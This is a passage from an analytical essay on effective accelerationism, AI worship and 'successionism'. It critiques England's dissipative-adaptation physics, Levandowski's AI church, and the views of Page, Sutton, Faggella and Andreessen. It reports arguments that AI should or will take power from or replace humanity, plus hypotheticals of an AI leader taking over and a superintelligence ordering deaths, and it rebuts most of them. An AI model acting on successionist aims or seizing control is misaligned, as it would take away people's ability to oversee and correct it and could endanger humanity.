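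- *Disorder.* $\Omega$ measures how many microscopic arrangements count as a given outcome. A messy outcome has an advantage because there are more ways to be messy. In the version that Perunov and colleagues published in 2016, a measure of how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium takes the place of this term.
- *Ease of return.* $\pi(B\to A)$ is the probability of going back from *B* to *A* with all motions reversed and the outside push run backwards. It seems odd that an outcome should be likelier if it is easier to undo, but a low barrier between two states helps travel in both directions.
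- *Average dissipation.* $\Psi$ is the average heat that the system releases on its way to the outcome, divided by the temperature. This term is the basis of dissipative adaptation.
- *Unreliability.* $\Phi$ measures how much the released heat varies from one path to another. More variation makes an outcome less likely.

A system that absorbs energy can get over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. If it then loses that energy as heat, it cannot easily get back. Over time it may accumulate such changes, and its shape will reflect the pushes it has received.

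Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle that sits between two barriers of equal height. Without a push, it is as likely to hop left as right. They make the left-hand barrier and the state beyond it rise and fall together, so that hopping back to the middle stays equally hard from either side. If the barriers are ten times the typical thermal energy, the particle is about 148 times as likely to hop left as right at the point in the cycle that most favors the left. Only the hop to the left releases heat.

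The word "exponentially" in the *Notes* is therefore accurate if the other three terms stay the same, because each extra unit of $\Psi$ then multiplies an outcome's relative probability by *e*, or about 2.7. But in most real systems those terms change, and the *Notes* leave them out.

A large value of $\Psi$ also does not mean that a system will keep releasing heat once it reaches an outcome, because $\Psi$ measures only the heat released on the way there. For example, a singer can shatter a wine glass because the glass absorbs sound so well, but the broken pieces absorb very little. England made this point in 2015, writing that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A commenter quotes the passage under the LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

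Simulations have produced similar results. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, cites one by England and two colleagues in which a simplified chemical mixture absorbed a lot of work and ended in states that were worse at absorbing it. He calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" because its link to real physical systems is unclear. *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks* (2017), which England co-wrote, showed that driven chemical networks tended towards extremes, absorbing either unusually much or unusually little from their surroundings.

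More dissipation does not always help living things. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) examines models of a molecular motor, a daily biological clock and how cells adjust to signals. In some models of that adjustment, more dissipation would upset the chemical balance a cell needs. Other physicists have proposed a broader principle that systems maximise their production of entropy. One of them, Garth Paltridge, used it to predict temperatures in the Earth's atmosphere fairly well. But according to *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), the principle is still not "well understood or widely accepted".

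England was careful about how far he applied his theory. In a 2016 Nautilus profile, *How do you say life in physics*, he avoids even the words "consciousness" and "information" because they carry too many meanings. The *Notes*, by contrast, apply his theory to consciousness, corporations and the universe within a page.

### A tree, the Earth and the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics and examines what it predicts about systems of different sizes. The smallest is a tree growing in a patch of soil sealed to everything except light and heat. This meets the theory's conditions, because the sun does work on the tree and the surroundings absorb heat. But total dissipation is about the same with or without the tree, because sunlight becomes heat whether it warms the soil directly or the tree uses its energy first. Rotting wood is closer to thermal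 equilibrium than living wood, so the theory, if anything, favours a patch with no tree.

A commenter objected that a tree dissipates more than bare ground and that a good seed in good soil will almost certainly grow. The essay's author replied that the first point depends on details such as the colour of the soil. The author accepted the second point but said that people know it from watching seeds and can't derive it from the equation, because the chance of a tree turning back into a seed is impossible to calculate. Another commenter suggested drawing the boundary around a volume of empty air, where sunlight would pass straight through unless something grew there to catch it. With that boundary the theory does favour growth, so its prediction depends on which boundary is chosen.

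The Earth as a whole also meets the conditions. It takes in sunlight and sends the same amount of energy back into space as heat, and what happens in between has little effect on the total. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but closer to the sun, so it receives roughly the same amount of solar energy, and it dissipates this energy without any life.

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are "far more efficient at producing heat" than a rock of similar mass. This is true, but a bonfire is more efficient still. Human energy use is also a small part of the planet's total, at about 20 terawatts compared with the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight the Earth absorbs. If the Earth's surface and clouds reflected 29 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them instead of 30, the planet would dissipate about 1,700 terawatts more, which is over 80 times all human energy use. Maximising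 the Earth's entropy production would therefore mean making its surface as dark as possible.

The theory does not apply to the universe as a whole. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it, so one of the two conditions fails. Ordinary thermodynamics predicts only that the universe will use up its free energy and grow cold.

Entropy would be a poor guide even if the theory did apply. Apart from the boundary of the observable universe, nearly all of the universe's entropy is in black holes, so a civilisation that tried to maximise entropy would throw its planets into them. Suppose instead that a future civilisation used all the light of the Milky Way, and then moved a black hole three times as massive as the sun to stop it from merging with another of the same size near an inhabited system. By the essay's calculation, this would prevent more entropy than the civilisation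 produced in 3 trillion years. The standard formula for a black hole's entropy gives a figure nearer 200 billion years, which is still well over ten times the age of the universe.

### Inevitability and the will of the universe

In the last step of their argument, the founders infer what people ought to do from what the universe does, but no description of the universe can settle that by itself. Verdon has answered on Twitter that the value systems that survive will be the ones that favour growth. That is a prediction, and someone who accepts it can still oppose those values.

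The demand that people help accelerate progress also conflicts with the claim that the laws of physics make accelerating progress inevitable. Inevitable progress would need no help, and if progress does need help, it is not inevitable and people have to decide whether they want it. In *E/acc rising*, Michelle Santiago Cortés quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Yet the movement's supporters spend much of their time attacking people who might stop it, whom they call "decels".

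Marxists faced the same objection in the 1890s, when the German jurist Rudolf Stammler remarked that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied that human action is among the causes of a revolution, unlike an eclipse. An outcome can therefore be inevitable because people will choose to work for it.

Verdon's reply is similar but weaker. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the universe is "biased towards certain futures", and that people who believe in a better future make it likelier. He said pessimism is also self-fulfilling, so he felt a responsibility to spread "viral optimism". This avoids the dilemma, since a tendency can exist without guaranteeing an outcome, and belief can affect what people build. But if the outcome depends on what people believe and do, people who vote for regulation are as much a part of nature as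 people who found companies. The physics then gives no reason to side with either group, and Verdon has to show that the future he wants is better.

Giulio Prisco, a writer whose Turing Church project seeks to join religion with future technology, endorsed the movement in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). He had looked for reasons not to call himself an effective accelerationist and found none. "Yes, we should align with the will of the universe," he wrote. He was less sure of the science, and thought that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. He had also held similar hopes since the 1990s, when he joined the extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists. His belief can therefore hardly have depended on England's equation.

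Verdon has also presented the movement as open to people with other beliefs. *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, an interview by the investor Joe Lonsdale, describes it as compatible with religion.

### The case for many experiments

The *Notes* also argue that nobody knows enough to direct technological progress from above, so a society should let many people try different things and keep what works. This is a much better argument, and it does not depend on England's work.

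The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against central planning in 1945. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. No planner could collect everything they know about their own factories, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived. The founders of effective accelerationism argue similarly, in the language of engineering, that regulators rely on crude models of how society will react, that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top affects everyone below.

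China's Great Leap Forward is an example of the second of these faults. From 1958, local officials greatly overstated harvests because their superiors wanted good news. The state took grain based on the false figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

The history of AI also supports the founders' argument. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers thought that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, were a dead end. The graphics chips that later made large networks practical were developed for video games. A committee in charge of AI research in 2000 would probably have funded other approaches.

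For the value of variety, the *Notes* cite a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form it concerns a population of competitors that grow at different constant rates. If $\bar r$ is the average growth rate, weighted by size, then

$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt}=\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the growth rates, a measure of how much they differ. Suppose that half of an industry grows by 10 per cent a year and the other half not at all. The average is 5 per cent and the variance is 0.0025, so the average will at first rise by a quarter of a percentage point each year, as the growing firms become a larger share of the whole. If every firm grew by 5 per cent, the average would never improve.

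"Fitness" in the theorem means only growth. A cigarette company that outgrows its rivals counts as fitter even if it harms its customers. Profit is also a fair sign of usefulness only when markets have rules against fraud and pollution. These are reasons for particular laws, but someone can accept them all and still think that central direction of technology usually goes wrong. The record of the past two centuries largely supports the founders' view on this point.

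### The problem of ruin

Learning from many experiments works only if someone survives to learn. When a restaurant fails, its owner loses money, but other restaurants stay open and some avoid the same mistake. Fisher's theorem describes a population that survives while its less fit members become a smaller share of it. Neither case resembles an experiment that could destroy the whole population.

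Suppose that each trial of a new technology carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster from which humanity could never recover, and that the trials are independent. The chance of surviving 50 of them is

$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

So there is about a 64 per cent chance of ruin, even though each trial was very likely to succeed. Competition raises the risk by adding trials, since ten companies that run five each run fifty in total. Experience may also give no warning, because there is about a two in three chance that the first 20 trials will all go well. If they do, the people who worried will seem to have been wrong.

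The figure of 2 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that accelerationists think AGI poses little or no existential risk. If the chance of ruin were one in 10,000 per trial, humanity would survive 50 trials more than 99 per cent of the time, and delay might well do more harm than it prevented. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely an unrecoverable failure is. Estimating this requires studying AI systems and what could go wrong with them. A general preference for markets doesn't help with the estimate, because past markets have mostly sold things that could not end civilisation.

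Verdon instead replies that caution can also be ruinous. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that stagnation is not really an option, because people cooperate more when there is growth to share. He also suspected that large AI companies encouraged fear of AI to get rules that would keep smaller rivals out. The *Notes* add that a civilisation that tries to stay as it is will eventually fail. A government that controlled all advanced AI might become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, and a small yearly chance of that would add up in the same way as the risk from experiments.

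This is a serious objection to putting one body in charge of AI, but a weaker one to limiting a few kinds of experiment. Governments certify airliners without designing them, and they restrict work on smallpox without restricting most of biology. A regulator still faces a smaller version of Hayek's problem, since it has to know which experiments are dangerous and may guess wrong. But a mistaken ban can be lifted later, at least while the regulator is still accountable to someone.

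An unregulated race may not preserve variety either. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps getting bigger. For example, if each AI's rate of growth is proportional to the square of its ability and one starts 10 per cent ahead of another, then by the time the follower has become ten times as able, the leader is eleven times as able as the follower. Such a leader might take over, ending the competition that the founders value.

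Lex Fridman raised a related worry with Verdon, that one person could use swarms of AI accounts to drown out everyone else online. Verdon answered that AI systems should also have freedom of speech, because they would eventually make good points about how to run society. That may be so, but a million accounts controlled by one person add very little variety.

The founders accepted some caution. The New Atlantis reports that both repeatedly said they supported work to align AI with human welfare, and that bayeslord called reliability engineering "valuable work". They objected that fear had become the main guide to what people built. Someone can agree and still want to test a powerful system before releasing it.

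### The movement by 2026

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he left Google, sold his car, gave up his apartment, moved in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on processors. This led to Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware that uses the random motion of heat. He plainly believed in the work. But founders of technology companies often take such risks without any theory of the universe, and Extropic had raised $14.1 million by December 2023, so his conduct doesn't show whether his theory motivated him or he only wanted to build a better chip.

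The movement's fame peaked in 2023 and 2024. Andreessen named both founders among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimist manifesto, and accelerationist ideas later found supporters in American government. By 2026, few people still used the e/acc label online. A 2025 essay in e-flux suggested that the older accelerationism might also have faded as a movement, along with the online platforms it depended on. AI was now in ordinary use, so believing in its importance no longer set anyone apart, and many people who had once been excited about it were worried about their jobs. *Failing the Future*, a political analysis, calls the most extreme accelerationism "more luxury belief than policy platform", because voters will stop technological progress if nobody deals with its risks. It adds that accelerationist political campaigners were still fighting the old battles against "doomers".

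Verdon was still arguing for acceleration in March 2026, when he debated Buterin on a podcast run by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's investment firm (*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, 2026). Buterin defended "d/acc" (defensive or decentralised acceleration), which favours technological progress but tries to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. They discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration and whether AI development should slow down. a16z crypto lists thermodynamics as the first topic after the opening.

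## AI as a god or as humanity's successor

Effective accelerationists expect minds to leave biological bodies, and few seem troubled by this, but they mainly want growth. Other people put AI itself first. One engineer registered a church to worship it, and others hold the view, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch named *successionism*, that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

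### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme in 2009, filed articles of incorporation in California in 2015 for a religious nonprofit called Way of the Future. Unlike members of most churches, its followers would first have to build their god. The University of Chicago Divinity School quotes the purpose he gave, which was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping it.

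*The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024) reports that the tax filings of Levandowski's church show no activities, assets, income or spending before 2017, and that it had no building, liturgy or website. In February 2017 Waymo, Google's car company, accused Levandowski of taking 14,000 confidential files when he left, and sued Uber, his new employer. On 16 May Uber threatened to dismiss him if he did not cooperate with the case. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which made him its leader until he died or resigned.

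Despite that timing, the church may not have been a legal manoeuvre. Levandowski had registered it more than a year before the lawsuit, and it would have been little use against a charge of stealing trade secrets. The anthropologist Webb Keane told Valentino that only Levandowski could say what his motives were.

Later in 2017 Levandowski told *Wired* that people were going to create what would "effectively be a god". He said it would not cause hurricanes, but he could think of no other name for something a billion times as intelligent as any person. Believers usually think of God as good, however, and intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness. Levandowski hinted that the machine might treat people as pets or as livestock, depending on how they had treated it. *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* (Wendland, 2022), a talk to German Catholics, describes the church's founding idea as a bargain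 in which the machine would owe its makers some gratitude. This idea is a milder version of the reasoning behind Roko's basilisk.

Levandowski began closing the church in June 2020, according to state filings cited in a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) dates its formal dissolution to the end of 2020. Between those dates, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Levandowski gave the church's $175,172 to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, because he wanted the money to have a more immediate effect.

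The church had held the same sum since 2017, and Futurism's *True Believer* notes that it never had rituals or gatherings. Google had paid Levandowski more than $120 million in incentives. Even if all the church's money came from him, he gave it about 0.15 per cent of those payments, which is hard to reconcile with Tillich's idea of a concern that a person puts above all others.

In November 2023 Levandowski announced that he was reviving his AI church. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* quotes his claim that the new congregation had "a couple thousand people". A year later Valentino could find only a Reddit group with 342 members, and it was unclear whether Levandowski was involved. One week, the group's prayer was a passage from a published collection of chatbots' conversations.

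There is even less evidence that anyone worships existing AI systems. *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats Silicon Valley gossip that engineers worship their own company's model, but this does not establish that any of them do.

People could also come to treat an AI as infallible without calling it a god or holding any religious belief. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, observes that nobody checks the multiplication of a one-dollar calculator. He imagines a superintelligence that ends a world war and then says that 100 people it names must die for the good of future generations. People who had learned to trust it might obey. That would be an easy mistake to make, but anyone can check a calculator's answer by hand, and success in ending a war doesn't show that the superintelligence is right about whom to kill.

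### Moravec's mind children

The idea that machines will succeed people is older than electronic computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a New Zealand newspaper that people were creating their own successors, which would one day keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. He advised his readers to destroy every machine.

Hans Moravec made a similar prediction in *Mind Children* (1988) but was content with it. He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals, which organic molecules at first helped and later displaced. Moravec thought machines would displace genes in the same way. In his view, people already inherit much of what matters through culture, and culture depends on human bodies only because machines cannot yet maintain and improve themselves. He expected that once they could, they would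 inherit human ideas without human bodies, so he called them the children of our minds. People would live off the machines' work for a time and then, as "their aged parents, silently fade away".

Cairns-Smith's theory remains speculative, and even if it is true, the clay crystals felt nothing when life replaced them. AI succeeding humanity would also differ from children succeeding their parents, because parents die whatever their children do, while humanity does not have to die out when machines become more capable.

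Moravec also described a way for people to join their successors. A robot surgeon would replace a patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stayed awake. A person can want this operation without agreeing that machines should replace everyone who refuses it. Harari's Dataists, who would have *Homo sapiens* replaced as the horse was, don't offer people a way to join their successors.

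### Larry Page and Elon Musk

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is probably the most powerful person reported by others to favour succession. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark recalls Page telling Elon Musk, during an argument at a party in California, that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page accused Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who treats a form of life as inferior because it is made of silicon rather than carbon.

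Musk gave his version under oath in April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said he told Page that was insane, and Page called him a speciesist. He testified that this remark was "the reason OpenAI exists". He wanted to create the opposite of Google, and he thought that meant an open-source nonprofit.

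Tegmark's account independently supports the report of the insult, but it is weaker support for the rest of the story. Tegmark describes Page as believing that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people left digital minds free, which is more hopeful than saying that human extinction would be fine. Musk also had a reason to tell the story as he did, because his case depended on the idea that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told" and reports that Musk said AI was safe only out of the hands of people trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit.

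Musk had other reasons to want a rival to Google. He testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a May 2015 email, Altman also argued that someone other than Google should build AI first, which was a reason to compete with Google whatever Page believed. Musk was already alarmed by October 2014, when he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Published accounts date the quarrel to either 2013 or 2015, so it may have caused his fear or only confirmed it.

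The quarrel with Page probably mattered to Musk. He gave OpenAI roughly $40 million and helped recruit Ilya Sutskever from Google, after which, he testified, Page never spoke to him again. But the quarrel is unlikely to be the only reason OpenAI exists, since Altman and the other founders had their own reasons. Page's belief had its clearest effect on Musk, who rejected it and funded a competitor. The testimony does not show that it changed anything Google built, and a search and advertising company had plenty of commercial reasons to invest in AI.

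### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial, error and reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for succession from four premises:

1. No government or organisation represents all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
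2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI or to AI-augmented people. He conceded that some versions of this future would be bad, so the four premises alone are not a reason to welcome it. He gave separate reasons for doing so. He said that the arrival of designed minds is, from the point of view of the universe, a great transition comparable to the formation of stars or the beginning of life, and that people can choose to regard these minds as their offspring and be proud of them. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. In a talk reported by NUS News, he was less guarded and called the likely outcome an "unalloyed good", though he expected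 superintelligent agents to take several decades.

The premises show at most that succession is likely. The lack of a world government makes limits on AI difficult but not impossible. Governments that disagree about much else have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though AI is worth far more money and will be much harder to limit.

The fourth premise depends on what the most intelligent beings want. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, pointed out that a baby has a lot of control over its mother because evolution made her care about it. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people that reliably, but the example shows that the more intelligent party doesn't always take control.

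Even if succession were certain, people could still regret it and try to postpone it, just as people who know they will die still pay doctors to help them live longer.

### Whether more intelligent beings matter more

The word "speciesist" comes from the debate about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that equal suffering matters equally, whatever the species or intelligence of the being that feels it. By his standard, ignoring the suffering of a conscious machine would be speciesist, but ignoring the interests of eight billion people who want to go on living would be just as wrong. If Page did say that their extinction would be fine so long as AI survived, that view conflicts with Singer's principle.

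Sutton's phrase "the point of view of the universe" also has a history in ethics, where Henry Sidgwick used it in 1874 to argue that no individual's good is more important than anyone else's. His principle requires fairness between beings whose lives can go well or badly, and it gives no special status to the most intelligent.

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams defended taking humanity's side. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without people. Williams thought the only question left to ask a human who agreed with them would be, "Which side are you on?" A successionist could reply that racists ask the same thing. That objection has some force against a person who would torture a conscious machine for convenience, but much less against one who only declines to be replaced, because beings that don't exist yet lose nothing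 if nobody makes them.

Sutton also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that in some contexts they might be more like citizens than tools, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He may well be right if some machines turn out to have interests. That would be a reason to be careful about whether to build them, but it would not entitle them to replace their makers.

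No one knows whether AI successors would feel anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a future full of technical marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Wendland said in 2022 that almost no researcher in the field expected existing digital computers to become conscious. He also warned that people might grant rights to a perfect imitation of consciousness, or take a conscious machine for an imitation and mistreat it. People could correct either mistake later, but if unconscious machines had replaced humanity, nobody would be left to notice the error.

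Successionists can reply that future machines might be conscious and much happier than people. If so, there would be a case for creating them, but successionists would still need to show why humans must disappear, since the universe has room for both.

### Offspring and consent

Calling the machines offspring suggests they will resemble their parents. Children have their parents' genes and usually grow up among people who love them, but they sometimes turn out badly. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would hand power to a generation of Nazis because they were kin. He suggested people should try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach.

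Sutton's own account of the great transition complicates his case for AI as humanity's successor. He contrasts replicated things, which people can copy without understanding how they work, with designed things, which their makers understand and can therefore change. By this standard, today's AI belongs mostly to the old age of replication, because engineers can copy a trained network in minutes but understand only part of how it works. People who handed power to such systems would be trusting something they had built but only partly understood.

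Sutton does set one condition. He told Patel it was very important that change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his first premise, because if no organisation can speak for humanity, none can consent to succession on its behalf. The few thousand people who build the most advanced AI have even less authority to do so. Sutton observes that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons and little over their own governments. That is true, but it doesn't mean they have agreed to be succeeded by AI.

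One could try to meet the condition by letting each person choose whether to merge with a machine or stay human. This would respect consent only if those who stayed human could keep their homes and livelihoods when their neighbours became far more capable, and somebody would have to protect them. Yet BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that Sutton argued in a 2025 speech against regulation driven by fear and in favour of "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines with different goals. Cooperation works well while each side has something the other needs, but people might have little to offer if machines did everything better.

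### The condition that a successor be worthy

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcaster, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a worthy successor to humanity, an intelligence so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". In June 2025 he gathered about 100 guests at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco to discuss the idea. Tangermann writes in *Perchance to Dream* that they included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. *Wired*, in a report partly republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, quotes Faggella as saying that the event was not about "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". He also said the big laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity but avoid talking about it.

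His condition is better than welcoming whatever comes, because it excludes a machine that fills the galaxy with paperclips and meets Patel's objection about the Nazis. It also separates who makes decisions from who lives, since a machine could determine the future path of life and still leave people alive and comfortable.

But the definition depends on a preference and leaves open whose it is. One person might gladly hand over the future to a machine that horrifies another. A very intelligent machine would probably also be very persuasive, so it could make people glad to be replaced whether or not it was worthy. Faggella measures worth by *potentia*, a term he takes from Spinoza for the powers by which a thing persists and acts. More of these powers would make a successor more capable but not necessarily more worthy, since a conquering army has many of them too. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*,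 Faggella asks guests from technology, policy and AI research how to define a worthy successor, so he evidently considers the question open.

Someone who takes the condition seriously has a strong reason for caution. Before handing anything over, people would need to know whether the machine was conscious, what it valued and whether those values would last, and nobody can yet establish any of these. Faggella accepts this, and told *Wired* that his group was, if anything, in favour of slowing AI down to make sure it was going in the right direction. A successionist and a person who wants humans to stay in charge could therefore support the same limits on AI for a long time, while disagreeing about what should follow.

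### How common the view is

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that the view might spread because it relieves distress. People find it painful to believe both that AI is advancing quickly and that it could destroy them, and the thought is easier to bear if they see humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The explanation is plausible, particularly for people who work on AI and want to feel that their work is good. But people can also relieve this distress by deciding that AI is harmless, and the view could be true even if people hold it for comfort.

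The evidence on how many people hold this view is mostly anecdotal. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* draws on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who called such people "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline is much stronger than the evidence, since the views of a few prominent people do not show what an industry hopes for, and Sutton holds his view openly rather than secretly.

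No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would welcome humanity's replacement. The closest large survey asked 2,778 of them how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and IFLScience reports an answer of about 5 per cent. That figure measures what researchers expect rather than what they want, so a successionist might think extinction very unlikely, and a researcher who thinks it probable might be working to prevent it.

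## Andreessen's manifesto, Thiel's lectures and US AI policy

Accelerationism found supporters in Washington. Hardly any politician would campaign for humanity's replacement, but faster growth is easier to promise. Two investors made the best-known moral arguments for accelerationism. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published a manifesto that reads much like a creed. Two years later Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, told private audiences that people who want to halt technology are preparing the way for the Antichrist.

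### Andreessen's creed

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) starts many sentences with "We believe", the opening words of the Nicene Creed. *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023) compares its frequent line breaks to a poem's. The manifesto follows a section headed "Lies" with one headed "Truth", in which Andreessen writes "I am here to bring the good news" ("gospel" means "good news").

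Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of 56 "patron saints" and promises that reading their work will turn the reader into a techno-optimist. The list includes the founders of effective accelerationism, Ray Kurzweil, Nick Land, Andy Warhol and the Ayn Rand character John Galt. It also includes Filippo Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism and later helped write the Fascist manifesto of 1919. Andreessen borrows a passage in which Marinetti called for poetry to be a violent assault on the unknown, and replaces poetry with technology.

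Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He says a campaign has been demoralising society for six decades under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "existential risk". He thinks the people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment and need help to escape it. Four months earlier he was harsher, comparing those who warn about AI to an apocalypse cult.

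"Patron saint" is also an ordinary phrase for an intellectual hero, and Andreessen does not present the manifesto as a religion. He calls it "a material philosophy" and praises markets for occupying people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". But he clearly values growth and technological progress most. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", and counts advancing technology among the most virtuous things a person can do. He expects this to bring goods as cheap as pencils and a population of 50 billion or more, spreading to other planets. He says this is not utopian, because he takes people as they are. Meyer (2023) disputes this in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

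As Andreessen points out, vaccines, electric light and the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution solved problems that had troubled people for thousands of years. But not everything good comes from growth. Foragers had friendship, for example. Like the founders of effective accelerationism, Andreessen takes the idea of a "techno-capital machine" from Land but insists that it serves people and that its purpose is a larger population.

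### Whether slowing AI costs lives

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing an AI which would have saved people is "a form of murder". The argument runs as follows:

1. AI will prevent many deaths, from disease, car crashes and even friendly fire in war.
2. If people slow AI down, it will begin to prevent those deaths later.
3. Some people will die in the meantime whom AI would have saved.
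4. Whoever caused the delay has in effect killed them.

Andreessen has a good case that fear of nuclear reactors led to deaths, because coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, even counting Chernobyl. But caution can also save lives. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. In other countries the drug caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies. Whether a delay does harm depends on what the delayed product would have done, and Andreessen assumes it would have done good.

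His argument therefore needs an estimate of risk. Suppose that AI would prevent *D* deaths a year, that people delay it by *t* years, and that the delay lowers the chance of a disaster that kills all *N* people alive by Δ*p*. The delay costs *Dt* lives and saves Δ*p* × *N* on average, so it saves more than it costs if

$$\Delta p > \frac{Dt}{N}$$

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion. For a delay of one year, this gives:

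| Share of all deaths AI would prevent | Lives the delay would cost | Reduction in risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 600,000 | 1 in 13,700 |
| 10 per cent | 6 million | 1 in 1,370 |
| 100 per cent | 60 million | 1 in 137 |

Someone who thinks that a year of safety work would cut the risk of extinction from 5 per cent to 4 should accept the delay, even if AI would otherwise abolish death at once, but someone who thinks the risk is one in a million should not. Andreessen gives no figure for the risk. An accelerationist can fairly answer that a delay might not lower it, since developers could waste the time or a less careful country could catch up. But that has to be argued for each proposed delay, and Andreessen objects to "any deceleration" without distinguishing between them. A rule that held back a few very powerful models would also not affect most medical uses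 of AI.

Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is too broad. If failing to create something that would save lives is murder, then it was also murder to invest in Instagram, as Andreessen's own firm did early on, instead of in a malaria vaccine.

Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value of their inventions, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The estimate covers who receives the gains, but not harm to bystanders, which buyers and sellers have no reason to count. Nordhaus, one of the 56 saints, won his Nobel Prize for work on climate change, which is a harm of this kind.

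Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI, so his beliefs match his financial interests. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki cites a *New York Times* report that President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires helped turn Andreessen towards Donald Trump. He may believe every word of the manifesto, but he could have done everything he has done in politics without believing it.

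### Thiel's Antichrist

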